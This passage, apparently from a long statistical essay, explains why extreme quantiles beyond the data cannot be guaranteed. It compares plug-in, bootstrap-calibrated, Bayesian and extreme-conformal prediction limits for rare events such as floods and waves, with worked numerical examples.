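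Averaging therefore seems a sensible default, and it spares the forecaster from relying on one arbitrary choice. But cross-validation can score predictions only at levels the data reach. In these simulations, 50 of the 500 observations lay above the validation threshold. A candidate that predicts those 50 well could still be badly wrong about the 1-in-10,000 level.

### Two tails that a sample cannot tell apart

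Suppose errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The 0.9999 quantile is 9.2, the 1-in-100,000 level is 11.5 and the 1-in-a-million level is 13.8. Now take a second distribution that is identical up to 9.2 but continues from there as a GPD with σ = 1 and ξ = 0.5, with no jump in the density. Its 1-in-100,000 level is 13.5 and its 1-in-a-million level is 27.2.

Both distributions lie in a domain of attraction, one with ξ = 0 and the other with ξ = 0.5. There is a probability of 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90, that a sample of 1,000 observations contains nothing above 9.2. Such a sample carries no information about which distribution produced it, however the forecaster chooses the threshold or estimates the parameters. A test that wrongly rejected the exponential distribution 5% of the time would detect the distribution with ξ = 0.5 at most 14.5% of the time.

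The second tail could also be much worse. As with the hypothetical river in the first section, we can place the top 0.0001 of the probability beyond almost any limit that a given rule would produce. In about 90% of samples, a limit meant to fail once in 100,000 days would then fail once in 10,000 days or more often.

A longer record moves the problem further into the tail but doesn't remove it. With a million observations, the same 90% applies to a change at the 1-in-10-million level. Engelke and colleagues point out that any statistical guarantee where there are no data requires additional assumptions. The domain-of-attraction premise is one, but it is too weak to give a guarantee at any given n.

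*Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity* (Boucheron and Thomas, 2015) describes the same difficulty as n grows. For any estimator of a positive ξ, and any schedule by which k rises with n while k/n shrinks, there is a distribution in the domain of attraction for which the estimator's bias shrinks arbitrarily slowly.

This premise alone is still enough to prove an error bound for the Hill estimator, which estimates a positive ξ by dividing each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest and averaging the logarithms of the ratios. In *Adaptive tail index estimation*, Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025) choose k by raising it in steps and stopping when the new estimate differs from an earlier one by more than sampling noise would explain. They prove that in finite samples the resulting error is at most about three times the bound for an ideal k, which balances bias against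 noise.

However, the ideal k depends on the unknown tail, so the forecaster cannot turn this into a numerical margin of error. Lederer and colleagues conjecture that no universal method can provide one without further assumptions. With ten candidate values of k and 95% confidence, their simplified bound guarantees an error smaller than ξ only if the ideal k is at least about 1,300. Their rule did well in simulations, particularly for badly behaved distributions, so the bound probably overstates the error for most data.

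### Second-order conditions

To get more, statisticians assume something about how fast the tail approaches its limit. For a heavy tail, a common version of this second-order condition is

P(X > x) = C x^(−1/ξ) [1 + D x^(ρ/ξ) + smaller terms],

where ρ is negative. The term with D is the main departure from an exact power law. If ρ is far below zero, the departure fades quickly, and if ρ is close to zero, it persists far into the tail. More general versions cover all values of ξ and allow ρ = 0, where the approach is slower than any power.

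Under this condition, the bias is roughly proportional to (k/n)^|ρ| and the standard error to 1/√k. Setting the two equal gives a best k proportional to n^(2|ρ|/(1 + 2|ρ|)) and an error proportional to n^(−|ρ|/(1 + 2|ρ|)). Boucheron and Thomas give the example of Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, for which |ρ| = 2/ν.

| Degrees of freedom ν | Shape ξ | \|ρ\| | Best k grows like | Data needed to halve the error in ξ |
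|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | n^0.80 | 5.7 times as much |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | n^0.67 | 8 times |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | n^0.50 | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | n^0.29 | 128 times |

According to *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient* (2013), Hall and Welsh proved in 1984 that no estimator can beat these rates across the whole class of distributions with a given ρ. The exponent approaches zero as ρ does. A forecaster who does not rule out values of ρ near zero therefore has no guaranteed rate of convergence, so some condition of this kind is unavoidable.

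Forecasters rarely know ρ, but this increases the error of a point estimate only slightly. Alexandra Carpentier and Arlene Kim proved a lower bound on the error, and Boucheron and Thomas give a shorter proof. For any estimator and any sufficiently large n, some distribution in the class produces an error of at least a constant times (log log n / n)^(|ρ|/(1 + 2|ρ|)), with probability of at least 15%. Not knowing ρ adds only the log log n, which is 2.2 for 10,000 observations, and Boucheron and Thomas's rule for choosing k achieves this rate.

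Not knowing ρ is a much bigger problem for confidence intervals. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient*, prove that no interval can both contain the true coefficient (1/ξ) with the stated probability for every distribution in the class and be about as short as if ρ were known. Some tails that approach the power law slowly are so close to faster ones that a sample cannot distinguish them. Such an interval exists only if those tails are removed from the class, and a forecaster cannot tell from the data whether the true tail is one of them. The forecaster can instead assume the slowest approach that seems possible and accept a wide interval.

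Second-order conditions also support results about coverage, but only in the limit of large samples. Dombry, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction*, prove that Bayesian intervals for an extreme quantile reach their stated coverage as n grows, provided that the bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error. The k that minimises the total error makes the bias comparable to the standard error, so it doesn't meet this condition. A forecaster who wants correct coverage must use a smaller k, which makes the estimate noisier.

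Their theorem also requires log(k/(np)) to be small compared with √k, where p is the target probability. For n = 1,000, k = 50 and p = 0.0001, these are 6.2 and 7.1, so the theorem offers little reassurance about a sample of this size.

*Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2023) bounds the coverage error of forecasts for future observations, given that they exceed a high level. If k grows like √n and about n^(1/4) past observations lie above that level, the error is at most of order n^(−1/16), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving that bound would take about 65,000 times as much data. Actual coverage may converge much faster than this upper bound, but asymptotic correctness alone can guarantee little about coverage for a record of ordinary length.

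### The normal distribution as a hard case

The normal distribution lies in the domain of attraction with ξ = 0, but it approaches that limit very slowly. The previous section defined φ(x) = P(X > x)/f(x), whose slope converges to ξ. The slope at the threshold u is a local shape parameter. A GPD with this shape and scale φ(u) usually describes the excesses better than one with the limiting shape. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) credits this observation to Fisher and Tippett in 1928. For the maximum of n normal variables, the approximation error shrinks like 1/log n with the limiting shape and like 1/(log n)² with the local one.

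For a standard normal variable, the slope is xφ(x) − 1. At the 95th percentile, x = 1.645 and φ = 0.485, so the local shape is −0.20. The corresponding GPD has an upper limit of 1.645 + 0.485/0.203, about 4.04. But the normal distribution has no upper limit, and its true 1-in-100,000 level is 4.26.

The local shape approaches zero only slowly as the threshold rises. It is −0.13 at the 99th percentile and still −0.06 at the 99.99th. It comes within 0.01 of zero only at nearly ten standard deviations, a level that a normal variable exceeds less than once in 10^22 draws.

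A fitted curve does better than the local one because it is fitted to all the excesses, including the largest, where the slope is closer to zero. The GPD with the same mean and variance as the normal excesses above the 95th percentile has ξ = −0.13, which is closer to the local shape than to the limiting one. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) notes that maximum likelihood estimates also tend to be closer to the local shape.

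The table compares the levels implied by three GPDs above the 95th percentile. All three use the exact normal distribution, so none of the differences come from sampling error.

| Probability of exceeding the level | True level | Local shape (ξ = −0.20) | Matching mean and variance (ξ = −0.13) | Limiting shape (ξ = 0), matching mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 2.95 | 3.09 | 3.28 |
| 0.0001 | 3.72 | 3.36 | 3.65 | 4.24 |
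| 0.00001 | 4.26 | 3.61 | 4.06 | 5.20 |
| 0.000001 | 4.75 | 3.77 | 4.37 | 6.17 |

With ξ = −0.13, a limit meant to fail once in 10,000 cases fails about 1.3 times as often as intended, which most users could probably tolerate. A limit meant to fail once in 100,000 cases fails 2.4 times as often as intended, and one meant to fail once in a million fails more than six times as often. The bias therefore depends on both the threshold and how far the forecaster extrapolates.

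The large-sample results above do not help here. Dombry and colleagues' coverage theorem for extreme quantiles allows ρ = 0 only when ξ is negative, and the normal distribution has ρ = 0 and ξ = 0.

The same pattern complicates the debate about whether human lifespan has a maximum. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) considers the Gompertz–Makeham model, a standard description of how death rates rise with age that puts no finite upper limit on lifespan. If lifetimes followed that model exactly, estimates of ξ from GPD fits would be negative at lower threshold ages and approach zero as the threshold rose. A negative estimate is therefore weak evidence for a cap unless it persists at higher thresholds, where there are fewer people to study.

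### Bounding the bias with knowledge or caution

A practitioner could reply that these constructions are too pessimistic, because anyone fitting a tail knows something about the data, and an engineer who knows the subject can bound the bias or add a margin that covers it.

Northrop and colleagues used oceanographers' knowledge to constrain an extrapolation from wave data. With a threshold at the 75th percentile, the Gulf of Mexico data gave a median of 56.7 metres for the highest significant wave height (a measure of how rough the sea is) in 10,000 years. The largest value ever measured was 20.6 metres. Oceanographers roughly judged that the 100-year figure was about 15 metres and that the 10,000-year figure was about 1.5 times as large. The statisticians doubled that ratio to be cautious, and used it to choose a prior distribution that made large values of ξ unlikely.

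The prior removed the most unrealistic estimates. With the threshold at the 65th percentile, it had little effect, because about 110 excesses outweighed it. At the 95th percentile, with 16 excesses, the final distribution of ξ was only slightly narrower than the prior. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the oceanographers' view of a 10,000-year wave, which they had not observed either.

A forecaster can also go wrong by applying knowledge too literally. Wave heights surely have a physical maximum, so some practitioners require ξ to be negative. Northrop and colleagues warn that this can make the estimates of rare events unrealistically small.

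The other reply is to publish a cautious limit, such as the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile. With 50 exceedances from a normal distribution, this would usually work. The standard error of ξ is about 0.13, so adding one standard error to the estimate of −0.13 brings ξ to about zero and raises the 1-in-100,000 level to 5.2, above the true 4.26. But the margin covers the bias only because the sample is small. With a million observations and the same percentile as the threshold, the standard error would be about 0.004 and the interval would narrow around 4.06, which is below the true level, so a forecaster with more data also has to raise the threshold.

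Setting ξ = 0 would be a better safeguard for this distribution. The normal distribution's local shape is negative and rises towards zero, so the limits are wide enough at every level in the table. A forecaster with good reason to expect this of another quantity could also set ξ = 0, although the limits would be wider than necessary.

So the practitioner's reply is reasonable when there is a specific reason to believe the tail changes slowly beyond the data and the target is perhaps ten times rarer than anything the sample can show, but it does not restore a general guarantee. For the exponential errors whose tail changes at 9.2, the margin needed depends entirely on the tail above 9.2 and cannot be estimated from a typical sample of 1,000.

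## Why an estimated extreme quantile is not yet a prediction limit

When the threshold is high enough that the excesses above it follow a GPD, the forecaster still has only estimates of σ and ξ. A plug-in limit treats those estimates as the true values, so on average it fails more often than intended, even when the first three premises hold exactly. The excess failure gets worse as the target event gets rarer. The fourth premise requires the interval to allow for error in the estimates.

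### Return levels, confidence intervals and prediction limits

Engineers usually describe rare events with return levels. The T-year return level is the value that the largest observation in a year exceeds with probability 1/T. It is a parameter of the distribution, like the mean, so someone who knew the distribution would know the return level exactly but not next year's largest observation.

The 100-year level is a poor prediction limit for the next 100 years, though people often read it as one. If years are independent, the largest of T annual maxima stays below the T-year level with probability (1 − 1/T)^T, which is close to 0.368 for large T. The level is therefore only about the 0.368 quantile of the T-year maximum, as *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* points out. The chance that at least one of the next 100 years exceeds the 100-year level is 63%, and the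 chance that two or more do is 26%. A flood wall would have to reach roughly the 950-year level to have a 90% chance of not being overtopped in the next 100 years.

A 95% confidence interval for a return level contains the true level in 95% of samples, but that percentage does not apply to future flows. McRobie (2018), in *Probability-Matching Predictors for Extreme Extremes*, notes that a designer who builds to the upper end of such an interval mixes two kinds of probability, for example by designing for the 1-in-10,000 event with 95% confidence.

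The next observation exceeds a prediction limit at miss rate α with probability α, where the probability is taken over both the sample and the new observation. Marginal coverage in conformal prediction averages over both in the same way. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021), in *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic*, call a method exact if its miss probability equals α whatever the true parameters are, and asymptotically correct if that probability approaches α as the sample grows.

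### A plug-in limit for an exponential tail

If ξ is known to be 0, we can calculate the plug-in limit's miss rate by hand. Suppose the forecaster has k = 50 exceedances and wants a limit that 1 in 500 future exceedances will go above. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, this is the 1-in-10,000 level used in the earlier examples.

The estimate σ̂ is the average of the 50 excesses, and the plug-in limit lies σ̂ ln 500, or 6.21σ̂, above the threshold. For a given σ̂, a new exceedance passes it with probability exp(−(σ̂/σ) ln 500). The ratio σ̂/σ is the average of 50 independent exponential variables with mean 1. For one such variable E, the average of e^(−sE) is 1/(1 + s). Taking s = (ln 500)/50 for each of the 50 variables and multiplying gives an average miss rate of

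(1 + ln 500/50)^(−50) ≈ 0.00286.

The target was 0.002, so the limit fails 43% too often.

The estimate σ̂ is unbiased, with a standard error of 14%, but the effects of its errors on the failure rate don't cancel. If σ̂ is 14% too low, the limit fails 2.4 times as often as intended, and if it is 14% too high, 0.4 times as often. The average of the two is 1.4.

The table gives the average miss rate as a multiple of the target for other cases.

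| Exceedances k | Target 1 in 50 | Target 1 in 500 | Target 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.40 | 2.23 | 4.14 |
| 50 | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| 200 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.19 |

The review *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) reports that the plug-in method's coverage error is of order 1/n under regularity conditions. Here k, the number of exceedances, replaces n. When k is large, the multiple in the table is roughly exp(L²/(2k)), where L is log(1/target). A coverage error of order 1/k can therefore be a large fraction of a small miss rate.

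This case has an exact solution. The ratio of a new excess to σ̂ is a pivotal quantity, meaning its distribution doesn't depend on σ. Setting (1 + c/50)^(−50) equal to 1/500 gives c = 6.62, so a limit 6.62σ̂ above the threshold has exactly the right average miss rate. This limit is about 6% further above the threshold than the plug-in limit. With u = 10 and σ̂ = 2, it is 23.2 instead of 22.4.

The expression (1 + y/(50σ̂))^(−50) is a GPD tail with scale σ̂ and ξ = 1/50. So allowing for error in the estimated scale makes the forecast distribution slightly heavy-tailed, even though the true tail is exponential.

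The forecaster also has to estimate p₀, the probability of passing the threshold, but this matters little. If the threshold is the 51st largest of 1,000 past errors, the estimate is 50/1,000, or 0.05. By the rank argument from the first section, a new error passes the threshold with probability 51/1,001, which is only 2% higher.

### Uncertainty about the shape

Estimating ξ as well makes the problem much worse. When the true ξ is 0, the estimated distance from the threshold to the 1-in-500 level has a standard error of 33% under the usual large-sample formulas for the GPD, compared with 14% if the forecaster knows that ξ = 0.

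The average miss rate no longer has a simple formula, but we can approximate it by treating the estimates of ξ and log σ as normally distributed with their large-sample variances and correlation. Under this approximation, the plug-in limit misses about 2.5 times as often as intended. More than half of the misses come from the 16% of samples in which the estimate of ξ is at least one standard error too low. To bring the average miss rate down to 1 in 500, the forecaster would have to set the target rate in the plug-in formula to about 1 in 7,000. If the estimates happen to be ξ̂ = 0 and σ̂ = 2, this raises the limit from 22.4 to about 27.8. If ξ were known, a limit of 23.2 would be enough.

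The true figures are probably somewhat worse, because maximum likelihood tends to underestimate ξ in small samples. In simulations with up to 60 exceedances, *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* finds that this bias persists and carries over to estimates of extreme levels. Maximum likelihood also tends to overestimate σ, which offsets only part of the bias in those estimates.

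Northrop and colleagues tested plug-in forecasts over much longer horizons. They simulated 500 observations, representing 50 years of ten storms each, from a distribution with an exact GPD tail above a known threshold. They fitted the tail, forecast the largest value in the next 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years, and then simulated that maximum. Over 10,000 repetitions, each tenth of the forecast distribution should have contained about a tenth of the simulated maxima. With maximum likelihood estimates, too many maxima fell in the lowest and highest tenths, which means the forecasts were too narrow, both for ξ = 0.1 and for ξ = −0.2.

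### Intervals for the level itself

Most software reports a confidence interval next to the estimated level. The simplest way to compute one is the delta method, which approximates the level as a linear function of the parameter estimates to get its standard error. The 95% interval is the estimated level plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the example with a limit of 22.4, the interval runs from 14.4 to 30.5.

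The symmetry of delta-method intervals is a mistake, because overestimating ξ by 0.1 moves the level much further than underestimating it by 0.1. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* tests these intervals on samples of 1,800 observations, fitting the GPD to the largest 20, 40 or 60 and estimating the typical maximum of 9,000 observations. An upper limit that should have been too low in 5% of samples was too low in about 30%. Working with the logarithm of the level reduced this only to between 20% and 30%. The paper recommends never using delta-method intervals for these quantities, which seems right.

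A profile-likelihood interval accounts for the asymmetry. For each candidate value of the level, the forecaster finds the best-fitting parameters among those that imply that level. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. For daily rainfall at Maiquetía airport in Venezuela, with 142 days above 27 mm, the estimated median of the 50-year maximum was 148 mm. The profile interval ran from 109 to 247 mm, extending about two and a half times as far above the estimate as below it.

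In the simulations, two-sided profile likelihood intervals based on exceedances usually had good coverage, but they tended to lie too low. Their upper limits could be too low more than twice as often as intended, which matters for a forecaster who only needs an upper limit. A higher-order correction to the likelihood reduced this problem when there were more than about 50 exceedances. The correction made the intervals about 25% wider with 60 exceedances and nearly twice as wide with 20.

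The bootstrap replaces these approximations with simulation. The forecaster draws many artificial samples from the fitted tail, refits the GPD to each, and uses the spread of the resulting levels.

None of these intervals is a prediction limit, and using the upper end as one can make the forecast interval wider than necessary. In the exponential example, the upper 95% confidence limit for the 1-in-500 level lies 8.0σ̂ above the threshold, and new exceedances pass it about 1 time in 1,600 on average, rather than 1 in 500. However, like the tolerance limits in the first section, it keeps the true miss rate at or below 1 in 500 in 95% of samples. The exact prediction limit does so in only about 65% of samples, and the plug-in limit in 48%. A city that builds one flood wall from one record may well prefer the upper confidence limit.

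### Turning the same tools into prediction limits

The bootstrap can also correct the plug-in limit directly. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) credits David Cox with the idea of calibrating plug-in limits in 1975, and Rudolf Beran with doing it by bootstrap in 1990, which avoids complicated formulas. For a tail forecast it goes like this:

1. Fit the GPD to the k excesses.
2. Simulate many samples of k excesses from the fitted curve, and compute a plug-in limit from each at some trial miss rate.
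3. Calculate how often new excesses from the fitted curve would pass those limits.
4. Adjust the trial rate until the average equals the target, and use the adjusted rate with the real data.

For the exponential tail, this gives the exact limit, because the plug-in miss rate doesn't depend on σ. The adjusted rate is 1 in 748. When ξ is unknown, the correction is only approximate, because the miss rate depends on the true ξ and the simulation uses the estimate instead.

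Tian and colleagues construct prediction intervals from a likelihood ratio test. They suppose that the new observation's distribution may differ from the data's in one parameter. The interval contains every value of the new observation for which the test would not reject that the parameter is the same in both. When a pivotal quantity exists, the interval is often based on it and so has exact coverage. Otherwise, they usually have to simulate the distribution of the test statistic, again using estimated parameters.

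### Averaging over the posterior

A Bayesian forecaster updates a prior distribution for the parameters with the data to get a posterior distribution. The posterior predictive distribution averages the GPD over that posterior. The forecast limit is the value of x at which the posterior average of p₀[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) equals the target p. In practice, the forecaster draws a few thousand sets of parameters from the posterior, averages their exceedance probabilities, and solves for x.

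The posterior also gives a distribution for the extreme quantile, but Dombry and colleagues stress that this is inference about a parameter. A 95% interval from that distribution is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Only the predictive distribution includes the randomness of the next event.

For the exponential tail, a prior proportional to 1/σ gives exactly the limit of 6.62σ̂ found above. The choice of prior matters more when ξ is unknown. Northrop and colleagues compared several priors in their simulations, all of which use 1/σ for the scale but weight ξ differently.

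| Prior | Weight on ξ | Forecasts of large maxima when ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | constant | too high |
| Maximal data information | e^(−ξ), for ξ ≥ −1 | too low |
| Jeffreys | 1/[(1 + ξ)√(1 + 2ξ)], for ξ > −1/2 | too low, by more |
| Modified maximal data information | e^(−0.6ξ), for ξ ≥ −1 | fairly accurate |

All of these did much better than the plug-in forecasts, which is impressive given the horizons. Each forecast used 500 storms, while the top tenth of 100,000-year maxima lies above a level that only about one storm in ten million exceeds. But the simulated tail followed a GPD at every level, so the test covers only parameter error. The statisticians also chose 0.6 after looking at the results of the same simulations, and they don't claim it is the best choice.

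With few exceedances, the predictive limit can be implausibly high. For the Gulf of Mexico waves in the previous section, a threshold at the 95th percentile left 16 exceedances. The posterior probability that ξ exceeded 1/2 was about 20%, and the probability that it exceeded 1 was about 5%. Suppose the tails with ξ above 1 give an average chance of 1 in 500 per year of exceeding some wave height. Weighted by their 5% probability, they add 1 in 10,000 to the predictive probability of exceeding that height. The predictive 10,000-year level must therefore be at least that high, whatever the other 95% of the posterior implies.

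With known parameters, the T-year return level lies below the median of the T-year maximum. In both of the wave datasets that Northrop and colleagues studied, however, the predictive 1,000-year and 10,000-year return levels, which account for parameter uncertainty, were far above the corresponding medians. An engineer's impression of the risk could therefore depend heavily on which of the two numbers they received.

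"Non-informative" priors can also fail to produce a valid posterior distribution. Zhang and Shaby derive a family of these priors for the GEV that depend on how its three parameters are ranked by importance. Some rankings give no valid posterior, whatever the sample size.

### What the large-sample theory adds

Dombry and colleagues prove that the posterior predictive distribution for a future exceedance approaches the true one as the sample grows. They measure the difference by Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between matching quantiles. Relative to the scale of the excesses, this distance shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√k. The theorem requires a prior that rules out ξ ≥ 1, where the mean is infinite, and ξ ≤ −1/2. All four priors in the table would have to be truncated to meet this condition.

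This is reassuring about the forecast distribution as a whole but much less so about its upper tail, which is the part the forecaster in the worked example cares about. An error of ten scale units in every quantile above the 1-in-500 level adds only 0.02 scale units to the average gap.

The theory does not favour the Bayesian forecast over the plug-in one either. Padoan and Rizzelli prove that regions built from plug-in densities also reach their nominal coverage in the limit. This is consistent with the 43% excess of failures at k = 50 in the exponential example, because the excess disappears as k grows.

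In simulations, Dombry and colleagues drew samples from nine distributions, three each with positive, zero and negative ξ. Even with 20 exceedances from 155 observations, 95% posterior intervals for the 0.999 quantile had coverage close to 95%, especially when the intervals were allowed to be asymmetric. This supports using the posterior to describe uncertainty about the quantile, but it doesn't test the miss rate of a prediction limit.

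### Designing for the right miss rate

One can also start from the target miss rate, rather than choose a prior and check the miss rate afterwards. McRobie looks for a limit that the next observation exceeds with probability 1/T for a GPD of any location, scale and shape ξ. Subtracting the smallest observation and dividing by the range removes the location and scale, so the miss rate depends only on ξ. McRobie then derives formulas that achieve the target exactly as ξ goes to plus infinity and to minus infinity, and constructs a predictor that satisfies both. For finite ξ, the match is approximate but close, and the method works with as few as three observations.

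In such small samples, protecting against extremely heavy tails requires very high forecasts. With three evenly spaced observations and a target of 1 in 100, the formula designed for the heavy-tailed limit alone puts the forecast 2^48 (about 280 trillion) sample ranges above the smallest observation. This forecast is exceeded at the target rate when ξ is enormous but is far too cautious otherwise, so McRobie needs a predictor that adapts to the sample. McRobie presents the adaptive predictor as a preliminary method whose usefulness remains to be determined.

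McRobie also shows that assuming a value for ξ is dangerous. The exact exponential predictor has the right miss rate at ξ = 0, but the rate quickly moves away from the target as ξ moves away from zero. In our example with 50 exceedances, the limit of 6.62σ̂ would fail more than twice as often as intended if the true ξ were 0.1. Because 0.1 is less than one standard error from zero, we would rarely detect the mistake from the data.

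A Bayesian forecaster can pursue the same goal with a calibrating prior, chosen for the miss rate it produces in repeated samples rather than as a statement of belief. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, apply this to climate studies, many of which fit a tail by maximum likelihood and report the resulting return levels. In their simulations, which include a GEV fitted to 50 annual values, a common amount of weather data, future observations exceed levels estimated this way more often than they should. For models with only a location and a scale parameter, a known prior removes the bias. The GEV and the GPD with unknown ξ have no such prior, and the best method they tried for these models reduced the bias substantially but did not eliminate it.

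Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, explain part of the difficulty. For a smooth model, the miss rate of a Bayesian limit differs from α by a term of order 1/n that depends on the prior. The prior that makes this term zero usually changes with α, so a prior tuned for 1-in-100 limits may be wrong for 1-in-10,000 limits. They propose choosing a prior that minimises an average of the bias across all values of α, with more weight on small values if the user cares most about extremes. If the model has several parameters, the resulting prior usually depends on the data.

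The theory assumes that the range of possible observations doesn't depend on the parameters, but a GPD with negative ξ has an upper limit of u − σ/ξ, which depends on both σ and ξ. The theory also holds α fixed while n grows. When n is 1,000, an error that is small compared with 1/n can still be large compared with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. So the evidence for calibrating priors in tail forecasting comes mainly from simulation.

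All these corrections assume that the model is right. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, note that an ordinary Bayesian forecast has no way to adjust for a wrong model, and may stay miscalibrated however much data arrives. They add a tuning parameter that widens or narrows the forecast distribution, and use bootstrap samples to choose the value that gives the right coverage. This could help an insurer whose model has too thin a tail at levels the data reach. It seems much less likely to help at the 1-in-10,000 level with 1,000 observations, because the data contain almost no evidence about how often such a limit fails.

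## Combining conformal calibration with an extreme value tail

Extreme conformal prediction adds a safety margin to each forecast, equal to the upper confidence limit for a high quantile of past errors. Pasche and colleagues first released the method in May 2025, and the journal *Extremes* published it in 2026. As in split conformal prediction, the method trains a model on one part of the record and uses another part to correct it. When the calibration set has too few errors to determine the correction by rank, the method calculates it from a fitted GPD. It uses an upper confidence limit instead of the estimated quantile to address the fourth premise, that the interval must allow for estimation error.

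### The algorithm

For an upper limit with miss rate α, the method goes like this:

1. Fit a model that forecasts the 1 − α quantile of the outcome under current conditions, using only the training data. Any model will do, including a black box with no theory behind it, but it needs some way to extrapolate, because the training data usually contain too few extreme outcomes as well.
2. Give each of the n calibration cases a score, the outcome minus the model's forecast of that quantile.
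3. Choose a high threshold for the scores and fit a GPD to the excesses above it. In their simulations, Pasche and colleagues use the 95th percentile.
4. Choose two small probabilities, α₁ and α₂, usually α/2 each. Compute a confidence interval for the 1 − α₁ quantile of the scores, with confidence 1 − α₂, and call its upper end B.
5. Add B to the model's forecast for the new case.

Most of these scores are negative because the flow on an ordinary day is far below its 1-in-10,000 level. If the model's quantiles were exactly right under all conditions, a score would exceed zero with probability α, so the ideal correction would be zero and any positive B would be entirely safety margin.

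If the model's forecasts are all 50 cubic metres per second too low, every score rises by 50, B rises by 50, and the final limit is the same as before. A constant error in the model therefore doesn't affect the limit, but an error that changes with the weather does, because the method adds the same B to every day's forecast.

Forecasters can run the method with an R package, *ExtremeConformal* (Pasche, 2025), which also includes a weighted version for data that change over time.

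### The coverage proposition

Let S be the new case's score and q the true 1 − α₁ quantile of the scores. The proposition has two conditions. The confidence limit B must be at least q with probability 1 − α₂ or more, and the two error probabilities must satisfy

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α.

The interval then contains the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof uses two events, S ≤ q and q ≤ B. If both hold, then S ≤ B, so the outcome is inside the interval. The first has probability at least 1 − α₁ by the definition of q, and the second has probability at least 1 − α₂ by assumption. B depends only on the calibration set, so the events are independent if the new case is independent of that set. The probability that both hold is then the product of their probabilities, which is at least 1 − α.

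For α = 0.0001, setting α₁ = α₂ = 0.00005 makes the product (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) equal to 0.9999000025, slightly above the required 0.9999. Pasche and colleagues also mention α₁ = α₂ = 1 − √(1 − α), which makes the product exactly 1 − α, but the difference is negligible at these miss rates.

The multiplication requires independence, not just exchangeability, but the proof can do without this step. The outcome can fall outside the interval only if S > q or B < q, and the probability that at least one of these happens is at most α₁ + α₂, however the two events depend on each other. The usual choice, α₁ = α₂ = α/2, makes this sum α and so gives the same guarantee without independence between the new case and the calibration set.

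Dependence can still invalidate the confidence interval, because the usual likelihood calculation treats the excesses as independent. If large river forecast errors come in wet spells of about five days, 50 excesses may carry little more information than ten independent ones, and the interval will be too narrow.

The proposition still holds under some kinds of dependence between errors. Suppose a badly set gauge multiplies every error at a site, past and future, by the same unknown factor. The errors are then exchangeable but not independent. If B is a valid confidence limit for each possible factor, the proposition holds for each factor, and therefore on average over the factors.

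The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that B is a valid confidence limit, and no limit that is always finite can be valid for every distribution at these levels. If one were, the proposition would give a finite prediction limit with a guaranteed miss rate below 1/(n + 1), which the first section showed to be impossible.

### A sufficient condition that is far from necessary

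The proof treats a miss as certain for every calibration set with B < q. But when B is slightly below q, a new score exceeds B about as rarely as it exceeds q. The proposition therefore requires a much higher limit than average coverage does.

An example without a tail model shows how much higher. Suppose a forecaster uses the largest of n calibration scores as B. The probability that B is at least as large as the 0.99995 quantile is 1 − 0.99995ⁿ. When α = 0.0001, the proposition requires this probability to reach 0.99995, which takes about 198,000 calibration cases. By the rank argument, 9,999 cases are enough for the same limit to have the same average coverage. The best choice of α₁ and α₂ only reduces the 198,000 to about 128,000.

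The gap is also large for the exponential tail with known ξ = 0 and 50 excesses. The exact limit for an average miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is 6.62σ̂ above the threshold. The estimated 0.99995 quantile is 6.91σ̂ above it, so the estimate is sufficient without a confidence margin. A one-sided 99.995% confidence limit for that quantile is 12.8σ̂ above the threshold, and new scores exceed it about once in 1.7 million cases on average.

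In return, a valid B also controls the miss rate for individual calibration sets, as other upper confidence limits do. The true miss rate is at most 0.00005 in all but 1 in 20,000 calibration sets.

### A 99.995% confidence limit from 50 excesses

When ξ is unknown, the forecaster has to approximate the confidence interval. Pasche and colleagues prefer profile likelihood, which includes every candidate value whose log-likelihood is within a set gap of the maximum. A chi-square approximation puts this gap at 1.92 for a 95% interval and 8.22 for a 99.995% interval. The 99.995% interval is two-sided, so its upper end should be too low in only 0.0025% of samples.

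Large-sample theory doesn't support such a small error rate. According to *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, the approximation behind each one-sided limit has an error of order 1/√k with k excesses. When k = 50, 1/√k is about 0.14, more than 5,000 times the error rate the method requires. The order of an error doesn't fix its size, so the actual error could be much smaller.

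The paper's simulations are more informative, although their smallest nominal error rate is 0.5%. With 60 excesses from a GPD with ξ = 0.1, upper limits meant to be too low in 5%, 2.5% and 0.5% of samples were too low in 9.5%, 5.5% and 1.5%. For a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, they were too low in 12.5%, 7% and 2%. The actual error rate was about 2 to 2.5 times the nominal rate at 5%, and 3 to 4 times at 0.5%. This trend is not encouraging, though we can't extrapolate it to 0.0025%, which is 200 times smaller than 0.5%. With 20 excesses from the same GPD, the limits were too low in 6%, 2% and 0% of samples, so the approximation can also be too cautious.

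The higher-order correction to the likelihood looks like a natural improvement to step 4, because its error is relative to the probability being approximated. With 60 excesses from the GPD, it brought the three rates to 5.5%, 3% and 0.5%. Checking any method by simulation at a failure rate of 0.0025% would take about four million samples to get 100 expected failures.

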